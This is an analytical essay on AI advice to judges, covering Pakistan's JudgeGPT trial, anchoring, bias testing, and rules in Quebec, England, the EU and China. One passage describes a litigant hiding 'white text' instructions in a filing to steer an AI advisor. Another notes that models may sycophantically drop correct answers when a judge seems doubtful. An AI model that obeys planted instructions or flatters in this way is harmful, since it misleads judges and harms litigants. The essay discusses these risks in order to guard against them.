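The main result is that courts resolved more cases. Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge, and the latest ones available covered 2024, before the two smaller groups had started. This result therefore can't compare the three groups. Mehmood and colleagues instead compared districts and found that the number of resolved cases rose more in 2024 where a larger share of judges belonged to the first 487 trainees. They estimate that a district going from no trained judges to all of them would resolve 9,239 extra cases a year. In the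 median district, about 20% of judges had trained, which gives 0.2 × 9,239, or about 1,848 extra cases. That is 6.3% of the average district's yearly total of about 29,200.

The result held up when the researchers left out one region at a time, and when they reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large. There are still reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect.

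If the whole gain came from the trained judges, each of them resolved about 32% more cases (9,239 ÷ 29,200). Yet active users held only 10 to 24 conversations a month with JudgeGPT in 2024, while judges reported deciding well over 100 cases a month, so most of their cases probably did not involve it. The number of resolved cases also varies widely from year to year, and nationally it rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. The method removes changes that all districts shared, but not a change that happened to be larger where more judges had trained. The number of judges trained in a district depended partly on how keen its judges were to enrol, as well as on chance. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more trained judges did not differ significantly from the others in caseload or staffing before the training. They added the court records to their plan after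 registering the trial. One of their summary tables also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot exceed 1.

The rate of appeals fell slightly, by less than 1% of its average of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. That is some reassurance that judges were not simply rushing, but the fall is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. An appeal also shows only that a party was unhappy enough to challenge the ruling. It will take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these decisions.

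The researchers measured writing quality by having a GPT model choose the better of two opinions by the same judge, one written before the training and one after. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with access and targeted training, against 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 pairs agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The model's ratings are therefore about as reliable as a lawyer's, but neither are very reliable. The improvement could be due to chance, since one of the paper's tests cannot rule out an effect of zero. The model may also favor prose that a language model helped to write.

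Cost may be the most useful figure for the hiring argument. JudgeGPT's infrastructure cost averaged $2.73 per registered user per month. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the tool saved about $38 for every dollar spent, compared with paying enough extra judges to resolve the same number of cases. This estimate excludes the cost of developing and supporting the tool, and it depends on the 6.3% gain. Even if the true gain were a tenth as large, the savings would still be several times the infrastructure cost.

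Judges' use of the tool declined. The number of active users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. Some judges may have moved to newer public chatbots, but they should have been reluctant to give up a tool that raised their output by a third.

In about a fifth of the requests, judges handed over substantive work. The average judge asked what the ruling should be in about 8% of conversations. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The targeted course led judges to use the model more for editing and summaries and less for open-ended legal questions, where it was more likely to invent an answer.

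The trial cannot show whether JudgeGPT steered the judge who asked about the two brothers, because the researchers varied only access and training. To measure steering, they would have had to vary the advice itself, for example by giving some judges an analysis that favoured one brother and others an analysis that favoured the second, and then comparing the rulings. The results are consistent with AI advice having changed no outcomes or thousands of them.

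### Treating like cases alike

A fast court can still decide two tenants' identical cases differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in one Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another. Differences in the applicants' stories are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Supporters of AI advice argue that some of this variation comes from what judges happen to read, overlook or remember, rather than from defensible disagreements about the law. If every judge started from the same analysis, that part of the variation should shrink. Each judge could still depart from the analysis when a case was unusual.

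Shared analysis could narrow the gap in two ways. The first is by informing judges. Suppose one judge in a deposit case finds the appeal decision on inventories and another misses it. Giving both judges a summary that includes the decision would bring them closer together without suggesting an outcome, and few people would object.

The other way is through an outcome suggestion. Suppose both judges know the law, but one would let the landlord deduct £400 for the floor and the other £1,200. The system recommends £600, and each judge gives the advice a weight of 0.5. They end up at £500 and £900, so the gap has halved from £800 to £400. In general, if two judges start at *a* and *b*, see a recommendation *r* and give it the same weight *w*, the new gap is:

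[*b* + *w*(*r* − *b*)] − [*a* + *w*(*r* − *a*)] = (1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)

The recommendation *r* cancels out of the gap between the judges. If the system had recommended the whole £1,800 deposit, the judges would have ended at £1,100 and £1,500, still £400 apart. Bad advice therefore brings judges as close together as good advice does. It may also make the error harder to notice, because disagreement between trial judges is one reason an appeal court settles a question.

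In the formula, the gap does not change when *w* is 0. An outcome suggestion can make judges more consistent only by influencing what they decide, so nobody can promise this kind of consistency without that influence. Supporters therefore have to show that the advice is good enough to justify its influence. The Pakistani trial does not support the consistency argument, because it did not measure whether judges decided similar cases more alike.

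### Bias that a court can test

Klapper sees an advantage over humans in Learned Hand's tool because it can be tested for bias. He does not claim that it is free of bias. "I'm saying we can test it and people have tested it," he told the reporters.

The argument that AI can be tested for bias has some merit. A tester could give a system the deposit file a thousand times under each of two tenant names that suggest different ethnic groups, then compare the recommendations. If they differed, the developers could change the system and run the test again. This test wouldn't work on a judge, because she would remember the file the second time. Her past rulings can't show whether she is biased either, because no two real cases differ only in the name. Researchers can give different versions of a hypothetical case to a large group of judges, but that measures the group's bias rather than hers.

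Litigants benefit, however, only if someone runs the tests and lets others see them. Learned Hand says it tests its tool for bias and accuracy, but LAist reports that the company has not published the results. The tool also combines models from three other companies, and test results for one combination may not hold for the next. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models, so that courts would not have to rely on vendors' claims.

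A harder problem is that judges still make the rulings, so testing the system alone can miss bias in the outcomes. Suppose the system recommends equally often for landlords and tenants, but judges follow it more readily when it favours landlords. The system would appear neutral in tests, yet tenants would lose more often than before. To detect this, a court would have to test the judges too, by comparing the rulings of those who see the advice with the rulings of those who don't.

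The Pakistani researchers made a limited attempt at this by having a language model score 4,252 opinions for reasoning hostile to women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Access to JudgeGPT did not significantly change either score, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change in either direction. The scores also measured only the language of the opinions, not who won.

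### Language models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has made a narrower argument and tried it out in his own opinions. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him in a lawsuit over an in-ground trampoline he had installed with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden "cap". The parties argued over whether this work was "landscaping" under his policy, but the court decided the appeal based on his insurance application. Newsom agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion about how courts might have answered the landscaping question.

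American courts usually give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning. Judges look for it in dictionaries, but these often list several senses, and a judge can pick the one that suits her. Language models are trained on vast amounts of everyday writing, so Newsom reasons that their answers are some evidence of how people use a word. EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces the text in which he asks judges to "consider" whether models "might" inform the analysis, repeating both words for emphasis. A model's answer would be one data point, alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation.

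Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, discusses this opinion together with a second one, in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). The question in that case was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant. The answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning, and he thought they varied much as ordinary people's answers would.

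Thirty similar answers show that the models are consistent, but the models could still be wrong about how people speak, because their training text may share the same slant. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, go further and argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

Asking a model about a word can also be close to asking it about a case. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, Newsom and a clerk asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard what "landscaping" means and whether it covers an in-ground trampoline. A dictionary could answer the first question, but the two sides disputed the second, and if the appeal had depended on it, the model's yes or no would have been an outcome suggestion.

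## The case for keeping AI out of judicial reasoning

Some courts think a judge should not ask a language model any question whose answer could decide a case, such as whether "landscaping" covers a trampoline. The clearest official statement of this view is Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed these joint guidelines on August 31, 2026. Under the guidelines, judging is an exclusively human act, and no judge may delegate any part of a decision to AI.

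### Quebec's guidelines

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited decisions that do not exist. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, and the defendants are appealing. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, but The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode made the courts' work on rules more urgent.

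The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026) describes a trial that ended the same month, in which 22 volunteer judges had nine AI agents to help with tasks such as writing, translation and legislative research.

The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts or evidence, determining outcomes or drafting any part of their reasons. Judges may use it for a few supporting tasks, such as finding information in a specified document. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, reports that the Canadian Judicial Council issued new national guidelines on October 20. These also apply to judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal and are looser in places.

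| Use of AI | Quebec's courts | Canadian Judicial Council |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the wording of a judge's own text | Yes, except draft judgments | Yes |
| Translating draft reasons | No | Only with independent checks |
| Writing a chronology | Yes, from facts the judge has picked out | Yes, from undisputed facts |
| Summarising a document | Yes, if purely descriptive | Yes, if the judge then checks it |
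| Looking for inconsistencies in the evidence | No | Only with independent checks |
| Finding the usual range of damages or sentences | Not among the listed uses | Only with independent checks |
| Settling a question of law or fact | No | No |

A judge can check that a range of damages is accurate, but checking it does not undo the effect of having seen it.

Most of Quebec's guidelines are recommendations. The chief judges use their firmest wording when they write that a judge "must not" use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons. The word "effect" makes this test hard to meet, since a judge may not notice that a summary has swayed her. For summaries, the courts allow AI to help report who said what, and in what order, but not to choose what is relevant or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because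 a one-page summary of a day's testimony leaves out nearly all of it, and somebody or something has to choose what stays.

*Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026) reports a lawyer's complaint that the courts list prohibitions without explaining how to use AI properly. The complaint is a little unfair, because the courts attach an optional eight-step checklist. But when a judge is unsure of an answer, the checklist's instruction is usually not to use AI.

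### A conclusion the judge cannot unread

The Los Angeles judge who feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis" was talking about petitions under California's Racial Justice Act. The act, passed in 2020, lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe resulted from racial bias. A prisoner files the petition directly with the court. If a judge finds it has merit, the court appoints a lawyer, receives briefs and holds hearings before deciding.

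According to LAist, two senior judges told colleagues at a lunch in March that Learned Hand's tool could one day generate tentative decisions on whether to deny these petitions or let them proceed. The court and the company deny planning this, although the contract would allow it. Klapper had also given the act as an example in his emails to Riverside officials.

The judge's fear rests on three premises:

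1. A judge who has read a conclusion cannot go back to not having read it.
2. The conclusion pulls her view towards it, even when she tries to ignore it.
3. Neither she nor anyone else can tell afterwards how much of her ruling came from that pull.

If all three are true, the only way to be sure the ruling is the judge's own is to withhold the AI's conclusion from her. Racial Justice Act petitions are especially worrying because the judge could read a tentative denial before the prisoner had a lawyer to argue against it.

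Judges regularly read other people's conclusions, which is one reply to this argument. Prosecutors recommend sentences, both sides argue in their briefs that they should win, and a judge who excludes a confession has usually read it first. But a judge knows which side a brief comes from and can compare it with the other side's, while AI advice looks neutral and comes with no opposing advice.

A better reply is to accept all three premises and have the judge write down her own view before she opens the advice, so that she forms at least that view without it. Quebec's courts partly accept this, since their checklist includes whether the judge formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. But a judge who must first analyse every petition herself saves much less time, and saving time is the main attraction of a tentative decision.

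### Writing reasons as a test

Another argument comes from Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A residential care provider in Montreal claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because its notice came too late. His award cited scholarship and case law that do not exist. The Superior Court could not annul the award merely for an error of law, and it rejected the claimants' objection to the result itself, but it annulled the award because the invented authorities undermined the integrity of the arbitration. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the use of AI was not in itself the ground for annulment.

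The judge, Martin Sheehan, quoted an earlier remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that, as anyone who decides cases knows, trying to write reasons for a first impression often shows that it was wrong. He also quoted *Baker*, a 1999 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that writing reasons can itself improve a decision.

The argument against AI-drafted rulings is that a judge's first impression is often wrong, and she discovers this when she struggles to justify it in writing. If AI writes the draft, she doesn't have to work out the justification herself, so she is more likely to keep the mistake.

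Suppose the judge in the deposit case is inclined to rule for the tenant because the landlord has no inventory. When she tries to write that the landlord cannot prove the floor was ever undamaged, she has to explain why the tenant's own email doesn't prove it, and she may find that she can't. A language model would have written a fluent sentence for her at that point, and it could have written an equally fluent one for the landlord.

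The Court of Appeal's remark carries weight because its judges write judgments regularly. But it is based on experience, and neither court measured how often writing changes a judge's mind or whether editing a draft is less likely to do so.

AI could also improve written reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* suggests that generative AI could help tribunals give reasons that are more transparent and intelligible than a person would write alone, but warns that a lazy decision-maker may let it make the decision. A judge could also finish her own reasons and then ask a model to find their weakest step. In the deposit case, it would probably point to the email. Quebec's guidelines also rule this out, because they say judges should not give draft judgments to an AI tool, so the ban protects one test of the judge's first view but gives up another.

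### Whose influence the advice carries

Lee (2026) bases her argument in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* on judicial independence. Section 11(d) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Lee reads this to mean that no outsider, including the other branches of government and the parties, may sway the judge's decision.

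The next premise is that whoever builds or runs an AI system influences its advice. A developer decides which sources the system searches, how much weight it gives to a court's rank and what its hidden instructions contain. The last premise is that the judge cannot see these choices, often because they are trade secrets. It follows that a company or ministry can influence her rulings without speaking to her.

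Suppose a justice ministry runs the system that advises criminal courts, and an official adds an instruction to "give due weight to deterrence". Recommended sentences rise by two months, and defendants across the country spend longer in prison, although parliament has changed no law and nobody has pressured a judge. The state has then lengthened the sentences of people it prosecuted, through an instruction it wrote itself.

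The influence can be objectionable even if it isn't deliberate. In the arbitration case, Sheehan quoted a Court of Appeal ruling that an award must reflect the opinion of the arbitrators alone, not that of third parties, "whether such third parties have an interest in the outcome or not". By that standard, a vendor should have no part in deciding the deposit case even if it has no stake in it.

Judges have always worked under some outside influence, however. Publishers write the headnotes judges read, and governments pay for their staff and databases. Independence requires that nobody can use such support to steer a ruling. A court could answer much of the objection by running its own AI system and publishing its instructions. Quebec's chief judges see potential in specialised tools that courts evaluate and authorise, although they would still keep AI out of legal reasoning.

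Letting courts control the AI system can also compromise a judge's independence, because she should be independent of her chief judge as well. A chief judge who cannot tell a colleague how to rule on written evidence could approve a system that recommends the same ruling to every judge.

### The right to answer

Courts follow the maxim *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), which entitles each party to answer the case against it. Supporters of a ban extend this right to anything that may influence the decision, including AI advice, which the parties normally do not see and so cannot answer.

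In the deposit case, the judge might read in the system's advice that a wooden floor loses its value over fifteen years and that this one is probably old. Neither party has raised the point. The landlord could have produced an invoice showing that he replaced the floor last spring, but he learns that its age mattered only when he reads the judgment. The Quebec guidelines advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that may affect a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

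The maxim has a second part, which Sheehan quoted as "he who decides must hear". A party has a real hearing only if the person who listens also decides. Barry Sookman (2026) reads the arbitration ruling as resting on this principle, because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect him to decide. Litigants do not choose their judge, so that part of the reasoning does not apply to courts. But the landlord who testifies about his floor is also speaking to the judge, and a system that reads the transcript afterwards has not watched him answer questions.

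The obvious remedy for undisclosed advice is disclosure. If the judge sent both parties the memo a week before the hearing, the landlord could bring his invoice. Parties might be better off than they are now, when they have to guess what the judge is thinking. Considered alone, the right to answer is therefore a stronger argument for disclosure than for a ban. Disclosure works less well for a prisoner without a lawyer, who may not be able to answer twenty pages of legal analysis. The remedy also fails if judges keep their AI use private, and Vernier reports that the Canadian Judicial Council does not generally expect individual judges to disclose it.

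### Why law clerks are a hard case

Many judges have law clerks, usually young lawyers who research cases, write memos and sometimes draft judgments. A clerk can suggest an outcome in a memo, and the parties don't see it. If these features make AI advice unacceptable, they should count against clerks too.

Sheehan, of the Cour supérieure du Québec, wrote that the rule against delegation does not forbid decision-makers from using researchers, clerks or translation help, or from consulting colleagues. Sheehan added that others may even help write the decision, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for it and nobody could think that someone else had taken over. The use of an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, so anyone who accepts clerks but rejects AI has to identify a relevant difference between them.

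The first possible difference between generative AI and a law clerk is accountability. The chief judges point out that generative AI is not accountable to anyone, whereas a clerk who invents a precedent may lose her job and reputation, which gives her a reason to check. The difference is smaller for a litigant, who cannot hold the clerk to account either. In both cases the judge signs the ruling and answers for it, and the guidelines expressly bar the judge from blaming an error on the tool.

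A more serious difference is that judges who use the same AI system share its errors. Suppose 200 judges each decide 50 cases a year that depend on the appeal decision about inventories, and all of them follow their adviser. If each has a clerk with a 5% chance of misreading the decision, about 10 clerks will misread it, and about 500 of the 10,000 rulings will be wrong. If all 200 judges use one system with the same 5% chance of misreading it, the expected number of wrong rulings is still 500 (0.05 × 10,000), but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

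If ten judges out of 200 contradict the rest, the disagreement is likely to prompt an appeal. But if all 200 make the same mistake because they use the same AI system, lawyers may take it for settled law. Once someone finds the mistake, the developer can correct it for every court at once, though this doesn't help the parties who have already lost.

A judge can also ask a clerk why the memo omits the tenant's email, and the clerk can say that she missed it or thought it irrelevant. A language model will answer too, but its explanation may not describe how it produced the memo. LAist notes that these models tend to produce sycophantic text, so the model may also abandon a correct answer because the judge sounds doubtful. In other respects the model is easier to question. It can immediately produce the opposing argument and has no pride in its first draft, while a clerk may hesitate to contradict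 the judge who will write her reference.

The anchoring argument and the argument from writing reasons also apply to law clerks. A clerk's conclusion can anchor a judge too, and a judge who signs a clerk's draft also skips the work of reasoning through the case in writing. Critics who rely on these arguments should also want judges to stop using clerks' drafts, or at least to form a view before reading them. The independence argument better distinguishes AI from clerks, because a judge usually chooses her clerk, and the clerk works for her rather than for a company with customers in many courts.

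Clerks could also bring AI advice into a court that has told its judges to avoid it. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* surveyed Canadian courts and found only three with rules on how clerks may use generative AI.

### The factual claims behind a ban

Part of the Quebec position needs no experiment. The chief judges regard judging as an exercise of moral responsibility that respects the dignity of the people in court. Someone who agrees may think that a litigant is entitled to a human decision even if a machine would make a better one. But AI advice leaves a human in charge, so even this argument needs evidence that the advice takes some of the decision away from her. The rest of the case for a ban depends on several other claims about how judges and AI systems behave:

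- Judges cannot set aside a conclusion they have read, and writing down their own view first does not solve the problem.
- A judge who edits a draft ruling finds fewer of her own mistakes than one who writes the reasons herself.
- The people who build or run a system can shift rulings without judges or parties noticing, and courts cannot prevent this by controlling the system themselves.
- AI can summarise testimony or documents without steering the judge. If it can't, even the uses that Quebec permits are unsafe.
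- Judges will comply. Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) acknowledges that several were already using AI on their own, without oversight, in 2024. If a ban only drives such use out of sight, parties will have even less chance to answer the advice.
- The mistakes that judges avoid by working without AI outnumber, or are worse than, the mistakes that AI would have helped them catch.

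## The case for AI advice within legal limits

Many courts and governments neither ban AI from legal reasoning, as Quebec's chief judges do, nor leave each judge to use it as she likes. They let AI analyse cases and adopt rules meant to keep the judge in charge. The argument for this middle view has three premises:

1. AI analysis saves judges time and can catch mistakes.
2. It becomes objectionable only when the judge loses her authority over the decision.
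3. Rules can prevent that loss.

The first premise has prominent supporters. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said he expected AI to enter every aspect of judges' work and to make justice quicker and its cost more proportionate. The third premise is the difficult one. Most of the existing rules leave the final decision to the judge but do little about the effort of disagreeing with a recommendation or its influence on the judge.

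### England and Wales

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. Under it, AI is to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, and a steering group under the lead AI judge assesses each new product or use before it goes ahead. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

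The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers daily use. The guidance lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task. Legal research and legal analysis are "not recommended", the latter because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This objection concerns the quality of public chatbots in autumn 2025, so a better model or one built for courts would remove it. Quebec's objection would still apply however much the models improved. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, also gives a reason beyond quality. Its guidelines, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, state that AI is not "presently" used for decisions or reasons because it "does not engage in a reasoning process".

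English judges must also "always read the underlying documents". This is a safeguard, because a judge who has read the tenant's email will notice when a summary omits it. But reading everything also takes up much of the time that summaries would save.

Verification works better for some outputs than for others. A judge can verify a citation by opening the case, and a chronology by comparing it with the documents. But she can verify a suggested outcome, such as "order the landlord to repay £1,800", only by deciding the case herself. The suggestion therefore saves her little work unless she decides less thoroughly because it looks right, in which case she hasn't properly verified it.

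Verification does not detect anchoring either. Suppose the landlord may deduct something for the floor, and any figure from £300 to £700 would be reasonable. Without advice, the judge would have chosen £400. The system recommends £600. She checks its reasoning, finds no error and, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, settles on £500. The advice has left the tenant £100 worse off, even though the judge reviewed, verified and approved it.

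The guidance also warns that parties could steer the advice with "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. The landlord could hide an instruction in his defence telling any AI system to treat the tenant's email as decisive. In response, the guidance stresses that the judge is personally responsible for whatever goes out in her name. But a judge who reads the defence on paper will not see the instruction, so she would have to notice that the advice was oddly one-sided.

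Birss uses AI in an order that avoids most of these problems. Rozenberg reports in *Judging AI* that Birss finishes writing a judgment, gives it to a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with its answers, but they have led him to clarify some wording. This is a strict form of judgment-first order, in which the judge records at least a provisional view before seeing the AI advice. The 2025 guidance does not direct other judges to work this way, and neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports such a requirement in the new statement.

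### The Crown Court assistants

The government has more ambitious plans for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Its press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* announced on 9 June 2026 that AI "legal assistants" would help with routine casework, including research and case analysis. Developers will first trial them in controlled environments. A separate tool will help judges schedule trials by finding cases that are ready and grouping similar hearings.

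It is less clear who will receive the case analysis. The press release refers to "legal professionals and staff" and mentions judges only as users of other tools. The New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) includes judges among the users of the assistants, which it describes as "yet to be developed". Scottish Legal News also reports that judges will have the assistants. It adds that the Ministry of Justice insists AI will play no role in judicial decision-making.

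If judges do receive the analysis, the ministry's assurance holds only if decision-making means the ruling itself and not the reading and thinking that lead up to it. An assistant that reads the papers and reports that the identification evidence is weak has decided nothing, but a judge who then rules on whether to admit that evidence has started from the assistant's assessment. Anchoring occurs during this reading and thinking, before the ruling.

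The plan also makes an earlier worry more concrete, because a government department would commission the software that helps criminal courts. The judiciary's steering group could provide some protection if it could read the system's hidden instructions and refuse changes to them. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants a thorough evaluation of the pilot. To be useful here, it would have to measure whether the assistants change rulings as well as how many hours they save.

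### What twelve British judges would hand over

Judges divide the work less neatly than the official formula does. In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen ran three hour-long focus groups for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* with 12 serving UK judges: five from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the county court. The researchers collected opinions about AI, mostly from senior judges, and did not observe anyone using AI advice.

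The judges most wanted to keep the "evaluative judgment" at the end of a case. One said that the point of appointing a judge is to have someone who notices when logic is leading to an unjust result. Supreme Court justices also wanted to keep writing their own judgments. A justice might use a judicial assistant's analysis of the cases or a chronology, but would then read the cases and go back to the documents.

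The British judges who discussed fact-finding would not let AI set out the facts at trial, where the judge has to decide who is telling the truth. On appeal, the facts are mostly settled and setting them out is "extremely tedious", so AI would be welcome there. The California and Pakistan tools described earlier serve trial judges, whose fact-finding is the kind these British judges would be most reluctant to hand over to AI.

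Several judges would go further than the position statement allows. They could imagine AI resolving many small money claims outright, such as a £500 dispute over a used car. They also thought it could recommend sentences. One judge argued that human involvement does harm in most minor offences, because each judge's preferences affect the result. Another said AI could save 10% of their time by reading the paperwork and producing "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is".

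That last proposal is an outcome suggestion delivered before the judge has formed a view, which is what Quebec's courts want to prevent. A judge who sees it as a time-saver may not see it as a threat to independence. Solovey and colleagues report concerns about unreliable answers, bias, privacy, the loss of skills and the public's suspicion that judges are rubber-stamping. None of the judges they quote worries that a suggestion might influence even a judge who has checked it carefully. One judge hoped that AI would counter confirmation bias because the system "doesn't know what you think the answer is", but a leading question would reveal the judge's view.

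The judges' worry about skills matters for the duty to verify, because a rule that relies on a judge to catch the system's mistakes assumes that she will keep the ability to do so. One judge said that browsing the papers turns up things that don't fit, which a reader who relies on AI output would never see. Another had seen junior judges use AI to generate model answers and feared that they would never learn to criticise such answers.

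The judges also disagreed, in effect, with the requirement to read everything. All agreed that there is sometimes an impossible amount to read, and one said that in some cases no human being can realistically absorb the material. A judge may then have to choose between an AI summary and a hurried skim, and the guidance doesn't help with that choice.

Some participants wanted a randomised trial that gave half the judges AI assistance, with the number of successful appeals as one possible measure. Another participant objected, "You'd have to have 500 years to generate enough data". A trial that gave judges hypothetical cases and varied the advice would need far less time, although the judges would know that nobody's liberty or money was at stake.

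### Why the EU classes court systems as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Point 8(a) of its Annex III, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, classifies as high-risk those systems meant to help courts research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular case. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, the classification is meant to address bias, errors and opacity in systems that could significantly affect democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial.

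Providers may offer "high-risk" systems if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the Commission's examples for courts. Applied to the deposit case, those examples give roughly the following classification.

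| What the system does | Status under the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Searches a database for "inventory" and summarises published decisions | Outside the high-risk class or exempt |
| Reads the file, selects the precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Suggests a result and wording from the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Drafts the judgment, even in a small claim | High-risk |
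| Arranges the documented events into a chronology | Outside the class if it doesn't evaluate the evidence |
| Improves the style of the judge's own judgment | Exempt |
| Compares the judge's draft with the file and lists factual questions she has missed | Exempt if it doesn't suggest answers |

The high-risk category begins near the lower levels of output. A system that only runs the judge's search words is a search engine, but one that analyses the facts to choose precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, whether or not it recommends an outcome. This makes sense because the choice of precedents can favour one side.

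The Commission is more lenient about chronologies. It regards arranging events as organising evidence without interpreting it. But someone has to decide which events to include. A chronology that starts when the tenant moves out omits the email she sent in her first week. Quebec's rule avoids this problem because the judge selects the facts first.

The last row of the table matters most for anchoring. The Commission exempts the tool because it checks work that the judge has already completed, much as Copilot does for Birss. If she used the same tool to assess which side the evidence favoured before she started writing, it would be high-risk. Tools used after the judge has reached her own view avoid most of the Act's burdens, so the draft guidelines give developers a reason to build them, but don't require courts to wait until then to use AI.

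The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by giving the judge the final say. Nor can it avoid the class by dividing the work among several modules that each look minor, because the Commission considers their combined effect. A team of AI agents that separately extract facts, find law and draft a ruling therefore counts as one system.

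However, a test based on intended purpose leaves a gap. The provider defines the purpose, so an ordinary chatbot that nobody markets to courts is not high-risk merely because a judge could ask it how to decide a case. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that repurposes a system for a high-risk use can become its provider. This might well apply to a court that set up a chatbot to advise its judges, but it is much less clear that it would apply to a judge who asks a chatbot a single question.

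### Article 14 and the new deadline

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and disregard or override its recommendations.

The article also names automation bias. Providers must enable those people to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for decisions that humans take. A judge should therefore know about the tendency, but nobody has to show that she has resisted it.

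How much this achieves will depend on how regulators read "enable". On a weak reading, a training session and an on-screen warning would be enough. On a stricter reading, the provider would have to test whether judges override wrong recommendations, and change the design if they don't. The wording supports either reading to some extent, since Article 14 requires effective oversight but gives no measure of it. The article does not mention anchoring, and its wording on over-reliance would not obviously cover a judge who moves £100 towards a reasonable recommendation.

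These duties will not apply to court systems until 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

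The delay arose partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, after missing deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the others. Until they publish a standard on human oversight, developers have little guidance beyond Article 14 itself on what the article requires of the interface a judge uses.

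### China, Colombia and Brazil

China has gone furthest in putting AI into courts, but its Supreme People's Court formally limits how judges may use it. The court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Field*, issued in December 2022, bar AI from making decisions in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

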